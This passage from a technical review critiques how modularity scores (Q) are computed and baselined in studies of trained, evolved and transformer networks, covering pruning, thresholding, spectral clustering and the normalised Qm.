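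At the strongest setting, removing all the recurrent connections from the networks without a distance penalty no longer changed their accuracy. A modularity score for such a network describes connections that make no difference to its answers.

Mészáros and colleagues do use a baseline in a second experiment. They took networks trained without regularisation, removed the longest 5% to 30% of connections and recomputed Q, ignoring weight sizes. Q rose clearly in networks whose neurons had positions, but only about as much as in a random matrix in networks where each connection had its own independent delay.

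The random matrix controls for sparsity but not for geometry. Removing long connections leaves neurons connected to their neighbours, which creates groups wherever the neurons are. A calculation that is not in the paper shows the size of this effect. If 128 neurons are scattered evenly over a square, with every pair connected, and the longest 30% of connections are then removed, about three-quarters of the removed connections ran between the left and right halves. Dividing the neurons into these halves therefore gives a Q of about 0.11, while the best partition of a random graph with the same number of connections scores about 0.06. A fairer baseline would apply the same pruning to neurons at random positions, or at the positions they had before training.

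### Ordinary networks with enmeshed clusters

Golechha and colleagues found little modularity in networks trained in the ordinary way. Their score, C, is the share of a layer's total squared weight that connects neurons in the same cluster. They adapted the spectral clustering method of Filan and colleagues to a single weight matrix and applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10. C was 0.6 with two clusters and fell as the number of clusters increased. They describe the clusters as "highly enmeshed" and report similar results for a small language model, Pythia-70m.

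Some papers compare C, the share of squared weight that lies within clusters, with 1/k for k clusters, so they compare a score of 0.6 for two clusters with 0.5. But 1/k is the expected value for equal clusters chosen without looking at the weights, whereas the 0.6 comes from a search, which can beat 0.5 even on random weights. For example, in a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and normally distributed weights, dividing the inputs in half at random and then putting each output with the half to which it has more squared weight gives a C of about 0.57. With 256 neurons on each side, the same procedure gives 0.54.

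A proper baseline would therefore bring the trained network closer to chance, so the missing shuffles matter less here than in a study that claims to have found modules. The design supports the claim that these clusters aren't separate enough to study in isolation, but it doesn't rule out small differences from chance like those Filan and colleagues measured, or a better partition that spectral clustering missed.

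Golechha and colleagues then added C to the training objective, using arbitrarily assigned clusters of equal size. A small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) with every component completely clustered. Rescaling neurons can't produce this result, because no positive factor turns a non-zero weight into zero. Starting from clusters found by spectral clustering gave no lasting advantage. The experiment shows that high clusterability is possible when training rewards it, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

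### Language models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a score of 0.283, close to the 0.3 that many users of Q treat as meaningful. But Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a Q* of 0.28 for a random graph with the same number of heads and links, so the score as it stands is no evidence of modules. Randomly assigning the link weights, which run from 1 to 3, would raise this baseline to at least 0.30. Heads with unusually many links would lower it, and the order of the layers could raise it. Only a shuffle that preserves both each head's number of links and the order of the layers would give a precise baseline.

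The search was fairly reliable. Over ten runs, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine of the ten partitions had five groups. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the reported partition and the others. Random graphs can also have stable partitions, though.

More interestingly, all five of the model's induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, fell in one group in every run. If the groups were unrelated to these heads and all heads were interchangeable, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. But the induction heads may be grouped together only because they lie in nearby layers or share the same heavily connected partners, so the comparison should use sets of five heads from the same layers with similar degrees.

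Keeping only the heaviest edges creates a similar problem. *Router Prior Bias* applies Louvain to sub-networks that are active together, keeping the top 10% of edges and repeating the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20%. For a layer with 64 sub-networks, the formula gives these scores for random graphs with equal weights:

| Edges kept | Q* expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
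| 20% | 0.24 |

A raw modularity score from a thresholded graph means little, and a stricter threshold will make any layer look more modular. Comparing the same layer before and after further training is safer, because keeping a fixed percentage of connections gives both graphs the same number of edges, although their node degrees can still differ.

Language-model studies with baselines can also fail to control for a confound. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which studies how transformers process rare words, compares selected groups of neurons with 100 random groups of the same size. This controls for size but not degree, and neurons selected for their importance may have heavier connections than typical ones. Random groups with matching degrees would be a better control.

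One of that paper's two scores, the modularity of the positive edges minus that of the negative edges, also needs careful interpretation. Each modularity is divided by its own total weight, so the negative edges count as much as the positive ones even if they make up only 1% of the weight. Random variation in a few negative edges can then change the score a lot.

*Transformer Connectomics* has a more suitable baseline for correlations than the edge swaps criticised earlier. It breaks each attention head's activity over time into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave and randomises its timing. This removes any coordination between heads but keeps each head's rhythm. Keeping the rhythm matters because two slowly varying signals can easily correlate by chance, and shuffling the time steps would underestimate how often this happens. To test Q, an analyst would rebuild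 the correlation graph from the randomised signals and run Louvain on it with the same settings.

### Evolved networks and the normalised Q

The idea that networks become modular under the right pressures predates deep learning. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks to detect certain patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". With a fixed goal, such as detecting whether both halves contained a pattern, the networks weren't modular. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved a separate module for each half.

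Kashtan and Alon corrected Q for chance with a normalised score:

Qm = (Q − Qrand)/(Qmax − Qrand)

Q is the network's own score, Qrand is the average score of randomised networks, and Qmax is the highest score possible for a network with the same degrees. A typical randomised network therefore gets about 0, and the most modular one gets 1.

For example, the two-triangle graph has 54 possible wirings, with an average Q* of 0.185 and a maximum of 0.357. The two triangles have the maximum Q*, so their Qm is 1. The ring with a chord that closes off one triangle has a Q* of 0.204, so its Qm is (0.204 − 0.185)/(0.357 − 0.185) = 0.11. The least modular wirings have a Q* of 0.122 and a Qm of −0.37.

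Normalising makes networks of different density easier to compare, but it isn't a significance test. One in nine random wirings of the six nodes also gets a Qm of 1, so a paper has to report the spread of the random scores separately. The result also depends on the null model, as any other comparison does. If the randomised networks ignore the layers, even an untrained deep network will get a high Qm.

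*The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* used the same retina task with a fixed goal and added a cost for connections. After 25,000 generations, the median Q* was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it, over 50 runs each. The difference is large and repeatable, but Q isn't normalised here, and the networks with the cost ended up with fewer neurons and connections.

Sparsity and layering could account for much of a high modularity score (Q). A network that combines its eight inputs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two has 15 neurons and 14 connections. Splitting it into two groups, one for each half of the inputs, gives a Q of 0.43, and splitting it into four gives 0.51. But a network of this shape could perform many tasks that need all eight inputs, including tasks with no separate parts.

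In the study, a connection cost also raised Q* on a task that can't be divided into left and right, where the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. Randomly generated networks with low connection costs also tended to be more modular. Both results suggest that a connection cost raises Q* whatever the task. However, Q* was higher on the retina task than on the indivisible one, so the task seems to contribute too.

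The partitions are stronger evidence than the scores. When the researchers divided each network into the two groups with the highest Q, the left and right inputs fell in different groups in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. Sparsity alone wouldn't make the groups match the two halves of the task. Geometry might, because the main version of the cost penalised long connections and the inputs for each half were next to each other. But the median Q* was still 0.35 when the input positions were scrambled, and a cost based only on the number of connections gave similar scores. To separate sparsity from organisation, one could swap connections within each layer of the final networks, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, and compute Q* again.

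### A replication that did not settle the question

The AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat the 2005 retina experiment and got non-modular networks with both fixed and switching goals. The team varied the mutation rate, the population size and how networks were chosen to reproduce. This result is a reason for doubt, but the team said the replication had "mostly" failed, and it chose the word "mostly" because the replication wasn't exact. The replication used a simpler selection method than the original and left out a second experiment with logic circuits.

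*The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, however, reports that networks evolved with switching goals were about as modular, at the best switching rates, as networks evolved with a connection cost. The effect was weaker when the goal changed slowly. Switching goals can therefore produce modular networks in at least one other implementation, but the result seems to depend on details of the simulation.

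As a possible explanation, the team suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may favour networks that are finely tuned to that switch, and these needn't be modular. It proposed testing this by switching among many goals that share the same parts, without repeating any. A proper comparison would run both versions with the same selection method and report Qm for every run.

### Dropout and the untrained baseline

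Dropout raised Q* more than L1 or L2 did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q* by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between similar and dissimilar units rather than from more groups. The effect was much weaker in wider networks. It was stronger in deeper networks, at least for the measures that relate units to the input, and there it came mainly from the early layers.

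The study uses 100 untrained networks per architecture as its reference. It scores one layer at a time, so depth can't create modules, and networks in the same experiment have layers of the same width. Comparing dropout rates therefore supports the claim that dropout changes the similarity graph. The untrained networks show whether the scores have changed since initialisation, but not how high Q* would be if the trained units were unrelated.

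Shuffling each unit's activations across images would give a baseline for the correlation graphs, and that baseline isn't zero. With many images, the shuffled correlations are tiny, but Q depends only on the relative sizes of the edges, which remain very uneven. For 64 units, with absolute correlations as edge weights, Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a Q* of about 0.09, however many images there are. A layer whose units all correlate strongly and evenly would score lower than this.

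Lange and colleagues caution that Q's null model may not suit groups of similar units, and that the increase in Q with dropout has little to do with the everyday meaning of a module.

A second-hand report raises a similar doubt about weight graphs. In a footnote to a list of proposed experiments, the AI Safety Camp team writes that, according to Filan, rerunning the experiments with a different measure of modularity showed no more modularity than expected by chance. The footnote doesn't give the measure, the networks or any numbers. The claim is plausible, since the same team found that scores based on weights and scores based on derivatives could give different answers about whether a small network was modular. But without the data, readers can't tell whether the original result was a false positive or the second measure was too weak to detect a small effect.
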